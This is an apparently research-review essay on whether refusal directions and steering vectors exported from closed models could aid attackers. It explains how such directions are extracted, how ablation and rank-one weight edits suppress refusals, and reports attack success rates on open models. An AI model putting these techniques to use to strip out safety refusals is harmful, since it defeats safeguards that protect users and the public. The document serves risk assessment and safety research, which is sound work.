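# Exported refusal directions and steering vectors of closed models as aids to attack

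## Closed models, activations and levels of access

A refusal direction is a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity. Anyone who can edit that activity while the model runs can use the list to make the model answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports finding such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds. Many of the most capable commercial systems are closed models, whose developers keep the weights and give outsiders access only through a controlled service.

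Outsiders can sometimes study the inside of a closed model, for example in an enclave, an isolated computing environment where they can run approved analyses on weights they cannot copy. A researcher who computes a refusal direction there might ask to export that one vector so that others can check the result. An attacker who obtained the vector could feed it to a steering interface, a service that lets users change a hosted model's internal activity without holding its weights. The attacker could also apply it to a related model, or use it as a guide in writing adversarial prompts, which are texts designed to get an answer where the model would normally refuse.

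Until recently hardly anyone could make such a request. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted full access to the internals of any closed model. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in May that outside evaluators need this access, and cited the use of steering in evaluating the closed model Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, but did not give them access to the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of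 what goes on inside a model. Mother Jones complained in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that nobody had spelled out what Goodfire's "deep access" covers. These cases are still exceptions, as most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

### What a model computes, and what a direction is

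A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the list. It computes an update and adds it, in two steps: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token by itself. For a token whose list is x, one layer does this:

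x̃ = x + Attention(x and the lists of all earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The numbers in it for one token at one layer are that token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but activations exist only while the model processes a particular text.

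An activation with 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and one measures how far an activation extends along it by multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the products. Take a toy model with only two dimensions, an activation of (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0). The activation's component along the direction is 3. Directional ablation removes that component and leaves (0, 4). In general, for a direction r and an activation x, the operation is

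x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x is the component just described. A steering vector works by addition. Adding (2, 0) to the toy activation gives (5, 4), and a longer vector pushes harder. In a real model the direction seldom lines up with a single coordinate, so an edit changes nearly all of the 8,192 numbers by a little.

Researchers widely suppose that models represent many recognisable concepts as directions, though this has not been proven. Arditi and colleagues list earlier work that found directions for truth, sentiment, humour and the language of a text. A probe is a small classifier that uses this regularity to read an activation without changing it, for instance to judge whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind computes r · x and compares the result with a threshold, so its parameters are a direction and one number, and whoever exports the probe exports a vector. That vector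 may not steer the model, because a direction can predict a behaviour well and still have no effect on it when someone adds or removes the direction.

Auditors have good reasons to want access to a model's activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An auditor limited to prompts can only collect examples and look for pandering. But if no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander to the user's politics.

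Models learn to refuse late in training. A model that has only learned to continue internet text will continue a harmful text as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further, on example conversations or on people's preferences between alternative replies, until it follows ordinary instructions and declines dangerous ones. This training leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training large models on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid their safety measures. Refusal is thus a fairly thin layer of behaviour over abilities that persist, which makes it less surprising that removing one direction can suppress it.

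Unlike a refusal direction, a harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of whether it goes on to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted the two directions at different tokens, harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens just after it. They also showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

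### Five abilities and the official levels of access

What an attacker can do with a vector depends on what else they can do to a model, so it helps to distinguish five abilities.

Sending prompts means typing text and getting text back. Reading activations means that the service also returns the model's internal lists of numbers. This is enough to compute a refusal direction, since the usual method only compares average activations on harmful and harmless requests, but not to apply it. Editing activations means that the service accepts a vector and adds it, or removes its component, while the model runs. An exported refusal direction is most useful to a user who can edit activations but not read them, because that user ordinarily cannot compute one except by blind search. Computing gradients means learning, for every number in the input or the activations, whether a small change would raise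 or lower a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a refusal. Gradients make the search for adversarial text more systematic, although they work less well on text than on images because text comes in discrete tokens. Holding the weights gives a user all of these abilities permanently and without supervision.

The literature on auditing uses coarser categories. Casper and colleagues define *black-box* access as access to prompts and outputs alone. *Grey-box* access adds limited internal information, such as activations or output token probabilities, and *white-box* access is unrestricted. They also define *de facto white-box* access, under which users can run any process on the system indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. An enclave with permissive rules would provide this kind of access. The definition rules out copying the weights but does not specify which of the small results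 from these processes users may export.

Charnock and colleagues also divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they class observing activations as grey-box and both viewing and changing them, together with access to gradients, as white-box. They then define three access levels that combine model access with information and time, meant to help in interpreting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. AL1 offers black-box access. AL2 adds training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples its output, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients. The list for AL2 omits reading activations, even though the paper classes this as grey-box access and AL2 is supposed to be the grey-box level. An evaluator at AL2 therefore could not compute a refusal direction in the usual way.

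The colours do not settle much by themselves, then. Casper and colleagues, too, include activations in their definition of grey-box access, and yet their table of techniques marks interpretability work and attacks on internal representations as impossible at that level; Charnock and colleagues count such attacks among the things that grey-box access permits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list activations and gradients together under "model internals", separate from weights, and do not distinguish reading from editing. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a British defence and security institute, recommends a single shared taxonomy. For a decision about export, a shared vocabulary would help only if it kept reading and editing apart. The three routes need the following:

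| Ability | Steering interface | Transfer to a related model | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Yes, to the closed model | Yes, to the related model | Yes, to the closed model |
| Reading activations | No | On both models, to fit a map between them; on neither if they share coordinates | On a stand-in model |
| Editing activations | Yes, on the closed model | Yes, on the related model | No |
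| Computing gradients | No | No | On a stand-in model, for an efficient search |
| Holding the weights | No | Of the related model, as a rule | Of the stand-in model, as a rule |

With a steering interface, the vector supplies what the attacker lacks. Transferring the vector to another model is harder, because models from separate training runs use their internal coordinates differently. The 8,192 numbers from one model can't be used in the other until somebody fits a map between them. Fitting the map requires paired activations (activations of both models on the same prompts), and an outsider normally cannot record the closed model's activations. A model made by further training the closed one may share its coordinates closely enough to need no map.

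Attackers who can only send prompts also can't enter the vector into the closed model, because it accepts only text. They would have to find words that move the closed model's activations along the vector, without being able to see those activations. They might search for those words using a stand-in model that they can inspect. But Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were ones that researchers had developed on an open model and then transferred. Those attacks didn't use any vector from the closed model.

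### Added risk

That last point is about comparison, and an export decision depends on comparison throughout. The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as scored by some stated judge. A success rate describes an attack as a whole. The enclave's operator has to decide about one ingredient of it. The relevant quantity is the added risk, meaning what an attacker achieves with the exported vector beyond what the same attacker, with the same access, achieves without it:

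added risk = success(access, with the vector) − success(access, without the vector)

Results from Arditi and colleagues show how much the two measures can differ. They edited the weights of Qwen 7B, an open chat model, to remove the refusal direction, and tried 159 harmful requests. The edited model complied with 79.2% of them, while the unedited model complied with 7.0% when asked plainly, so the edit appears to add 72 percentage points. But anyone who can edit the weights can also compute gradients, and a gradient-based search that optimises a separate text for each request reached 79.5%. The edit does not improve on that success rate, though it is simpler and covers every request at once. Such an attacker also does not need an exported direction, since Arditi and colleagues extracted and selected theirs with about 320 prompts. Receiving the vector would therefore save someone who already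 has the weights about an afternoon's work, but it could provide much of the increase from 7% to 79% for someone whose steering interface accepts vectors and returns no activations.

The result also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text. On Llama-2 7B, the edit reached 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Someone who holds the weights will delete the system prompt, but a customer of a hosted service may be unable to, so the lower figure is the better guide for that customer.

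The idea has a precedent in the debate over whether developers should publish weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues for assessing the *marginal risk* of open models relative to existing technology, closed models or another stated reference point. Its framework has six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of marginal risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. The step on existing defences is easy to forget when assessing a vector. Hosted models often have separate filters that scan prompts and outputs, and removing a refusal direction from the model does not disable them. A success rate measured on an open model without such filters may therefore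 overstate what the same edit would achieve against a commercial service.

Any such comparison can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports assessing marginal risk and criticizes most evaluations for not doing so systematically, but it adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow later, and it proposes triggers for fresh evaluation. This concern applies to vectors because nobody can recall a file once it is public, and a vector that is useless today may become useful if the developer later opens a steering interface. This is a reason to run the comparison for access that attackers may plausibly gain as well as for the access they have. Going back to the raw success rate would not help, since it is no better at predicting which interfaces will open.

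A reviewer can't judge an export by its file size and has to look at what the numbers represent. A vector of 8,192 coordinates at two bytes each takes up 16 KB, less than many e-mails. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the same precision, take up about 140 GB, more than eight million times as much. A cap on outgoing data that would stop a thief from copying the weights would let the vector through. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about parameters. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant security risk, they argue, but sharing the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. The length of a full vector also reveals the width of the model's residual stream, the kind of architectural detail that Charnock and colleagues name as sensitive intellectual property.

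## How one direction switches refusal on and off

Such a 16 KB file stores the difference between two average activations. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activations over each group, and subtracted one average from the other, a method called difference-in-means. The harmful instructions came from public test collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks.

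The result depends on where in the text one records the activations. A chat model never receives a bare instruction. The software around it adds a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the beginning of the reply. While the model processes those tokens, it has read the whole request and has not yet written anything. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, use the same tokens, and add that activations there carry less of the content of the individual request. For each layer and each template token the calculation is

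r = μ − ν

where μ is the mean activation on harmful instructions and ν the mean on harmless ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share. It keeps everything that separates them on average, which may be more than a tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could easily name. They call them refusal directions because of their effect.

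A model with 32 layers and five template tokens yields 160 candidate directions. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They measured how much removing each candidate reduced refusals of harmful instructions, whether adding it caused refusals of harmless ones, and how much removing it changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. Among the candidates that passed the last two tests, they chose the one that reduced refusals most. As a quick substitute for generating full replies, they used the probability of the few tokens that usually begin each model's refusals, such as "I cannot" for Gemma. The selection took about an hour even for the largest models.

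They also left out candidates from the last layers. A direction that close to the output may represent little more than the word "I", and a model that cannot produce "I" cannot begin its usual refusal, whatever the earlier layers computed. To check that the finished edit had not simply stopped the model from producing the words of a refusal, they asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did so word for word.

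Because of this selection, a finished refusal direction reflects the results of 160 trials on the model as well as an average. An outsider who cannot edit activations could not have run those trials. Someone who received a file with all the candidates would still have to run them, but could probably do so with a steering interface.

### Adding and removing the direction

A model with three-dimensional activations can illustrate both operations. Suppose its mean activation is (3, 1, 2) on harmful instructions and (0, 1, −2) on harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 0, 4). The second coordinate is zero because it is the same in both means. Dividing r by its length, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, gives the refusal direction r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one.

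To cause refusals, Arditi and colleagues add the full difference to the activations of every token, at the layer where they found it:

x′ = x + r

Adding r to an activation of (2, 5, 1) gives (5, 5, 5) and raises its component along r̂ from 2 to 7. The length of r matters because adding r to the average harmless activation, (0, 1, −2), gives exactly the average harmful one, (3, 1, 2). Adding a much shorter vector would leave the harmless activation almost unchanged.

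To prevent refusals, they use the directional ablation described earlier:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is the same as the component r̂ · x. For x = (2, 5, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2r̂ = (1.2, 0, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), which has no component along r̂ because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Ablation does not use the length of r, so someone who receives only the unit vector can ablate with it but would have to find a suitable length before adding it.

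Subtracting r also suppresses refusals. On Llama-3 8B, subtracting r and ablating r̂ each cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. Subtraction changes only one layer, but it does more damage to the model's other behavior. In the example, harmful instructions have an average component of 3.4 along r̂ and harmless ones −1.6. Subtracting r lowers the harmful average to −1.6, where harmless activations normally lie, but it also lowers the harmless average to −6.6, far from anything the model usually produces. Ablation sets both to zero. Measurements by Arditi and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They computed the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on its own replies to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 for the unedited Llama-3 8B, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

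The harmless average in the example is −1.6, so zero is not quite a neutral value either. Siu and colleagues describe a variant, affine concept editing, which removes the component and then restores the average value for harmless instructions. This requires knowing that average, which cannot be obtained from the direction alone.

### The same edit made in the weights

Ablating once may not be enough, because a later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues therefore repeat the operation after every attention step and every MLP, at all tokens. Someone who holds the weights can get the same effect by changing the model's file once. Each attention step and each MLP ends in a matrix W, which turns some internal values t into the update Wt that the layer adds to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with

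W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

which removes the component along r̂ from every column of W, just as ablation removes it from an activation.

The two methods agree because removing a component from a sum is the same as removing it from each part. In the example, the ablated activation (0.8, 5, −0.6) has no component along r̂. If the next layer adds an update of (1, 2, 2), the sum is (1.8, 7, 1.4), which has a component of 2.2 along r̂. Ablating the sum gives (0.48, 7, −0.36). Removing that component from the update first gives (−0.32, 2, 0.24), and adding this to the activation also gives (0.48, 7, −0.36).

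This reasoning requires that the first activation have no component along r̂, so the edit must also cover the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their first activations. It must also cover any constant terms that the layers add. After that, no part of the model can add a component along r̂, and ablation during the run would have no effect.

This is a rank-one edit because every column of the matrix it subtracts, r̂r̂ᵀW, is a multiple of r̂. An attacker who has the weights therefore needs only the direction to make the edit. Because the edit is equivalent to ablating the direction at every layer and every token, results from edited weights also apply to users of a steering interface that allows such ablation.

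### Refusals before and after

The experiments covered 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The main test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. None of these requests was used to extract or select a direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. When the direction was ablated, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe replies.

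Arditi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, adding r while the models answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and to list present continuous verbs, saying that this would be illegal and unethical. A direction that merely accompanied refusal would probably not work both ways, so the results are good evidence that r has a causal role.

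The success rates quoted earlier for Qwen 7B and Llama-2 7B come from a comparison with other attacks, which covered six of the models. It used 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and HarmBench's own classifier determined whether each attack had succeeded. The figures below are attack success rates in percent. All columns except the last use the model's default system prompt. The "prompts alone" column gives results for an automated attack that needs no access to the model's internals and works on one request at a time.

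| Model | Plain request | Prompts alone | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 58.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 51.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 54.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The results are very uneven. A customer with a steering interface can send prompts as well as vectors, so added risk is more fairly measured against an attack by prompts alone (the second column) than against a plain request. Measured this way, removing the direction gains 21 to 33 percentage points on the Qwen models, compared with about 70 over plain requests. On the two larger Llama-2 models with their system prompt in place, the attack by prompts alone did better than removing the direction. However, the table reports each attack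 separately, and a real attacker could combine them, so the vector may help an attacker by more than the difference between the columns.

The system prompt makes the largest difference for Llama-2. Its default prompt contains explicit safety instructions, whereas Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues suspected that this wording explained the gap, so they gave the edited Qwen models the Llama-2 prompt. The success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% on Qwen 14B. They then tried 12 system prompt settings on each of the two 7B models. The success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, though the reason is unclear. An operator therefore can't count on a strict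 system prompt to contain the edit without testing it on the specific model.

There is also reason to be cautious about the Qwen rows, because all three Qwen models in the table are first-generation. Siu and colleagues left that generation out of their own comparison, partly because earlier work had reported "pathological refusal behavior" in it.

### What the scores count

Arditi and colleagues scored the replies to JailbreakBench in two ways. The refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" anywhere. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The refusal score takes little compute and is transparent, but it doesn't measure whether a reply without a stock phrase would be of any use to an attacker. The safety score reflects the reply's content, but it depends on another language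 model's classification.

The refusal score and the safety score can disagree in either direction. An edited Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained why it is not. An edited Gemma 7B, asked how to make a bomb, listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are ingredients for a bath bomb. Neither reply contained a refusal phrase or was harmful. An edited Qwen 72B, given another request, first declined as an AI language model but then outlined what the user wanted. On Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 but the safety score only from 0.97 to 0.15. About 14% of the replies were therefore scored as neither refusals nor unsafe, if we ignore replies like Qwen's that contain a refusal phrase but are still unsafe.

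Siu and colleagues criticise the quick test used to select the direction on similar grounds. A reply that begins with "I" may go on to comply ("I can do that!"), and one that begins with "Here's" may go on to refuse ("Here's why I cannot help"). Their own method ignores the output and chooses the candidate direction that, when removed, makes the activations for harmful requests most similar to those for harmless ones and, when added, does the reverse. They report that it steers about as well as earlier methods, which is some reassurance that the original result did not depend on matching particular words.

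Keyword counts seem to mislead more on some models than on others. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), whose title uses a nickname for this kind of weight edit, cites a comparison with human labels. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a dedicated safety classifier 0.61, and language models trained as judges about 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Young's own experiments on edited models, keyword counts and the safety classifier gave similar refusal rates on average, but differed by a mean of seven percentage points on individual models. That difference is small beside a fall from 95% to 1%, but it could easily reverse a ranking of two methods that perform about equally well.

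### Effects on other abilities

The weight edit would be of little use if it also ruined the model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues ran all 13 models on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness before and after the edit. Excluding truthfulness, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%.

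Every edited model scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with drops of 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and safety training also affects how models answer these. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons why a government might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues regard all their measures of coherence as flawed, so they used several.

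These results show only that a model keeps its existing abilities after the edit. Young cites a study in which removing a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter almost unchanged on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. The harm an edited model can do thus depends on the knowledge it had before the edit. Experiments on small open models can measure how often a vector gets past refusals, but they probably understate how useful the answers would be if the vector worked equally well on a leading closed model.

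### Repetitions on newer models

Arditi and colleagues made their measurements in 2024 on models that are now old, but later work has repeated the central finding on newer ones, with some complications. Siu and colleagues applied the original selection method to eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which studies Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, confirms that removing the direction lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) finds the same two-way effect for a related direction in eight models, including one from the Qwen3.5 family. The changes were smaller, with refusal falling by 0.09 to 0.28, but the edits touched only two token positions, and only while the model was reading the prompt. In the same experiment, random directions of equal length changed refusal by at most 0.02, so the effect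 does not come merely from disturbing the activations.

Reasoning models are a harder case because they write a long chain of thought before answering, and the decision to refuse may come at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of these models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They computed directions by comparing prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. On 487 prompts not used to compute the directions, ablating a direction taken from the chain of thought reduced the share of outputs scored as refusals from 60.0% to 7.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 93.4% to 3.5% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

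The same intervention was less effective on a stricter test. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, and rated replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. With the intervention, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.50 and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.52. Performance on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms, a much larger drop than in the 2024 experiments. When the direction was taken from the end of the prompt instead, 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never finished, and some of its chains of thought looped or turned to gibberish.

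Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the ablation on OLMo-3, a recent 7-billion-parameter chat model. Removing one direction lowered its refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00, though there was not much refusal to remove, and left its moral judgements essentially unchanged. He also used the same method to find a direction in the model before its chat training, and compared the two. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, where 1 means identical directions and values close to 0 mean unrelated ones. He concludes that chat training largely builds the refusal direction afresh. Arditi and colleagues had concluded the opposite after finding that four models, before chat training, already respond to harmful text along the chat model's refusal direction. The two studies used different models and measurements, so both observations may be correct.

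Refusals have not become steadily harder to remove. Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that, after edits of this kind, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than its predecessor and 37 points more. Work such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that one direction does not fully explain refusal, because directions from individual types of refusal transfer poorly to the others.

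### What holding the weights made possible

Arditi and colleagues tested no closed model, and they say their findings may not generalise to state-of-the-art proprietary models, or to larger and future ones. A developer may also have trained a closed model to resist ablation of the refusal direction. Young cites adversarial training of Llama-3-8B, which cut the success rate of this edit from 53% to 10%. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a commercial model has had such training.

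The experimenters also had the weights throughout, and they never measured how useful the vector was apart from that access. Someone who receives an exported direction does not have to extract or select it, but must still apply it. The 2024 experiments applied their vectors under ideal conditions, at every layer and every token, with no provider to limit or log the edits.

The method can remove refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing. Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing it did not substantially change the risks of open models, because anyone with the weights could already train refusals away. They did so themselves by training Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful examples for about ten minutes, which lowered its safety score to 0.08, below the score after ablation. A customer of a closed model cannot retrain it at will, so this argument does not apply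 to a refusal direction exported from an enclave.

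## What a single refusal direction does not control

Withholding a refusal direction protects a closed model only if no other vector has the same effect. Experiments since 2024 have found that many directions can cause refusals, fewer can remove them, and some refusals barely respond to any single direction. If an enclave's reviewers block only the outgoing vectors that lie close to one known refusal direction in activation space, they may therefore miss others that also suppress refusals.

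### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model is unqualified to give. Two concern requests beyond the model's abilities, including questions that treat it as a person with a body, and two concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, a collection built around harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The paper used difference-in-means to compare 32 requests of each kind with 32 harmless ones on Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B.

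The eleven directions differed widely on Gemma. Cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Chance differences between small samples can't explain this, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations while the models answered 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless. They had picked the requests so that each unedited model refused exactly half of each kind. With nearly every direction added, all three models refused almost everything. The hate speech direction raised Gemma's refusal rate to 100% for both kinds, and the direction for incomplete requests raised it to 92% and 94%. The one clear exception was on Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50%.

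The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. When steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma always gave its own limits as the reason for refusing. With the main safety direction, it always cited harm or ethics. The link was weaker in the other two models, where steering with the person-related direction also led most often to safety refusals.

Simple geometry explains much of this. The unit vectors r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding 5r₂ = (3, 4) to an activation raises its component along r₁ by 3, so someone who wants an effect along r₁ can get it by adding a large enough multiple of r₂. Ablation can't be strengthened in the same way, because it already removes the whole component along the ablated direction. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 5 along r₂, and ablating r₁ leaves (0, 4),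 which still has a component of 3.2 along r₂. In general, if the similarity is c and the activation lies along r₂, ablating r₁ leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the component along r₂. At a similarity of 0.5, three quarters of it remains.

The eleven directions had different effects when ablated. For some of them, the table gives the percentage of previously refused requests that the model no longer refused.

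| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety collection | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The direction in the last row came from a pool of prompts drawn from each kind of refusal in turn. Averaging over the pool keeps what the kinds have in common, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a substantial core. They looked for that core with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features were active in refusals of every kind, while many others were active in only one or a few kinds. Steering with the average of ten refusal features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and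 random features had a much weaker effect.

The low figures for the main safety collection fit poorly with another result in the same paper, in which ablating the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on two collections of harmful requests but left refusal rates of 30 to 50% on requests unrelated to safety. The mix of test requests probably explains part of the gap, so single cells of the table are weak evidence. The difference between the mixture and the individual directions is much larger and appears on all three models.

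For a decision about whether to export a direction, the prompts used to derive it matter more than the label on the file. For example, a researcher might request the XSTest direction to study needless refusals, but on Qwen that direction removed nearly three quarters of all refusals.

Even refusals for lack of knowledge overlap with safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, 2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, one makes a similar request about a real and sensitive target, and the other two are answerable versions of these. They subtracted the model's activations on each answerable version from those on its counterpart, then averaged the differences for each type of refusal. Across six models, the two averages had a similarity of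 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. That is higher than for most of Joad and colleagues' pairs, perhaps because the matched prompts removed differences of topic.

A probe that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An exported "I don't know" direction would therefore carry some information about safety refusals, but less than a safety-refusal direction would carry about knowledge refusals. Probe accuracy alone cannot show how many safety refusals the "I don't know" direction would remove.

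### Many directions that each suffice

Difference-in-means produces one direction for each set of prompts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched with gradients instead, adjusting a vector step by step until it controlled refusal. They found several independent directions, and also whole regions of directions that they call concept cones. Given vectors v₁ to vₙ, a cone contains every combination

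λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors this is a wedge, and all directions between its edges belong to it. If every direction in a cone controls refusal, there are infinitely many refusal directions.

If a later layer produces a refusal only when signals along two perpendicular directions are both strong, removing either signal would prevent the refusal. An experimenter who tested only one direction would then mistake it for the only one. If either signal could produce a refusal by itself, an attacker would have to remove both. Wollschläger and colleagues also warn that perpendicular directions can influence each other through the model's later, non-linear computations, so they test for independence by intervening rather than inferring it from the angle.

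How many directions must someone edit at once? Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably. Control should improve as directions are added up to that number, and hardly improve beyond it. They stack k directions as the rows of a matrix V. Addition and ablation then become

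x′ = x + Vᵀα and x′ = (I − P)x

where α lists how hard to push along each direction, and P projects an activation onto the space that the k directions span. With k = 1 these reduce to the operations on a single direction. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the intended change and remained coherent.

Tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B used one, two, three and five directions. One direction was enough to cause or suppress refusals of harmful requests, and using more added little. This held even when the prompt included an instruction to decline harmful requests. The result is compatible with concept cones, since a model can have many directions that are each enough on their own.

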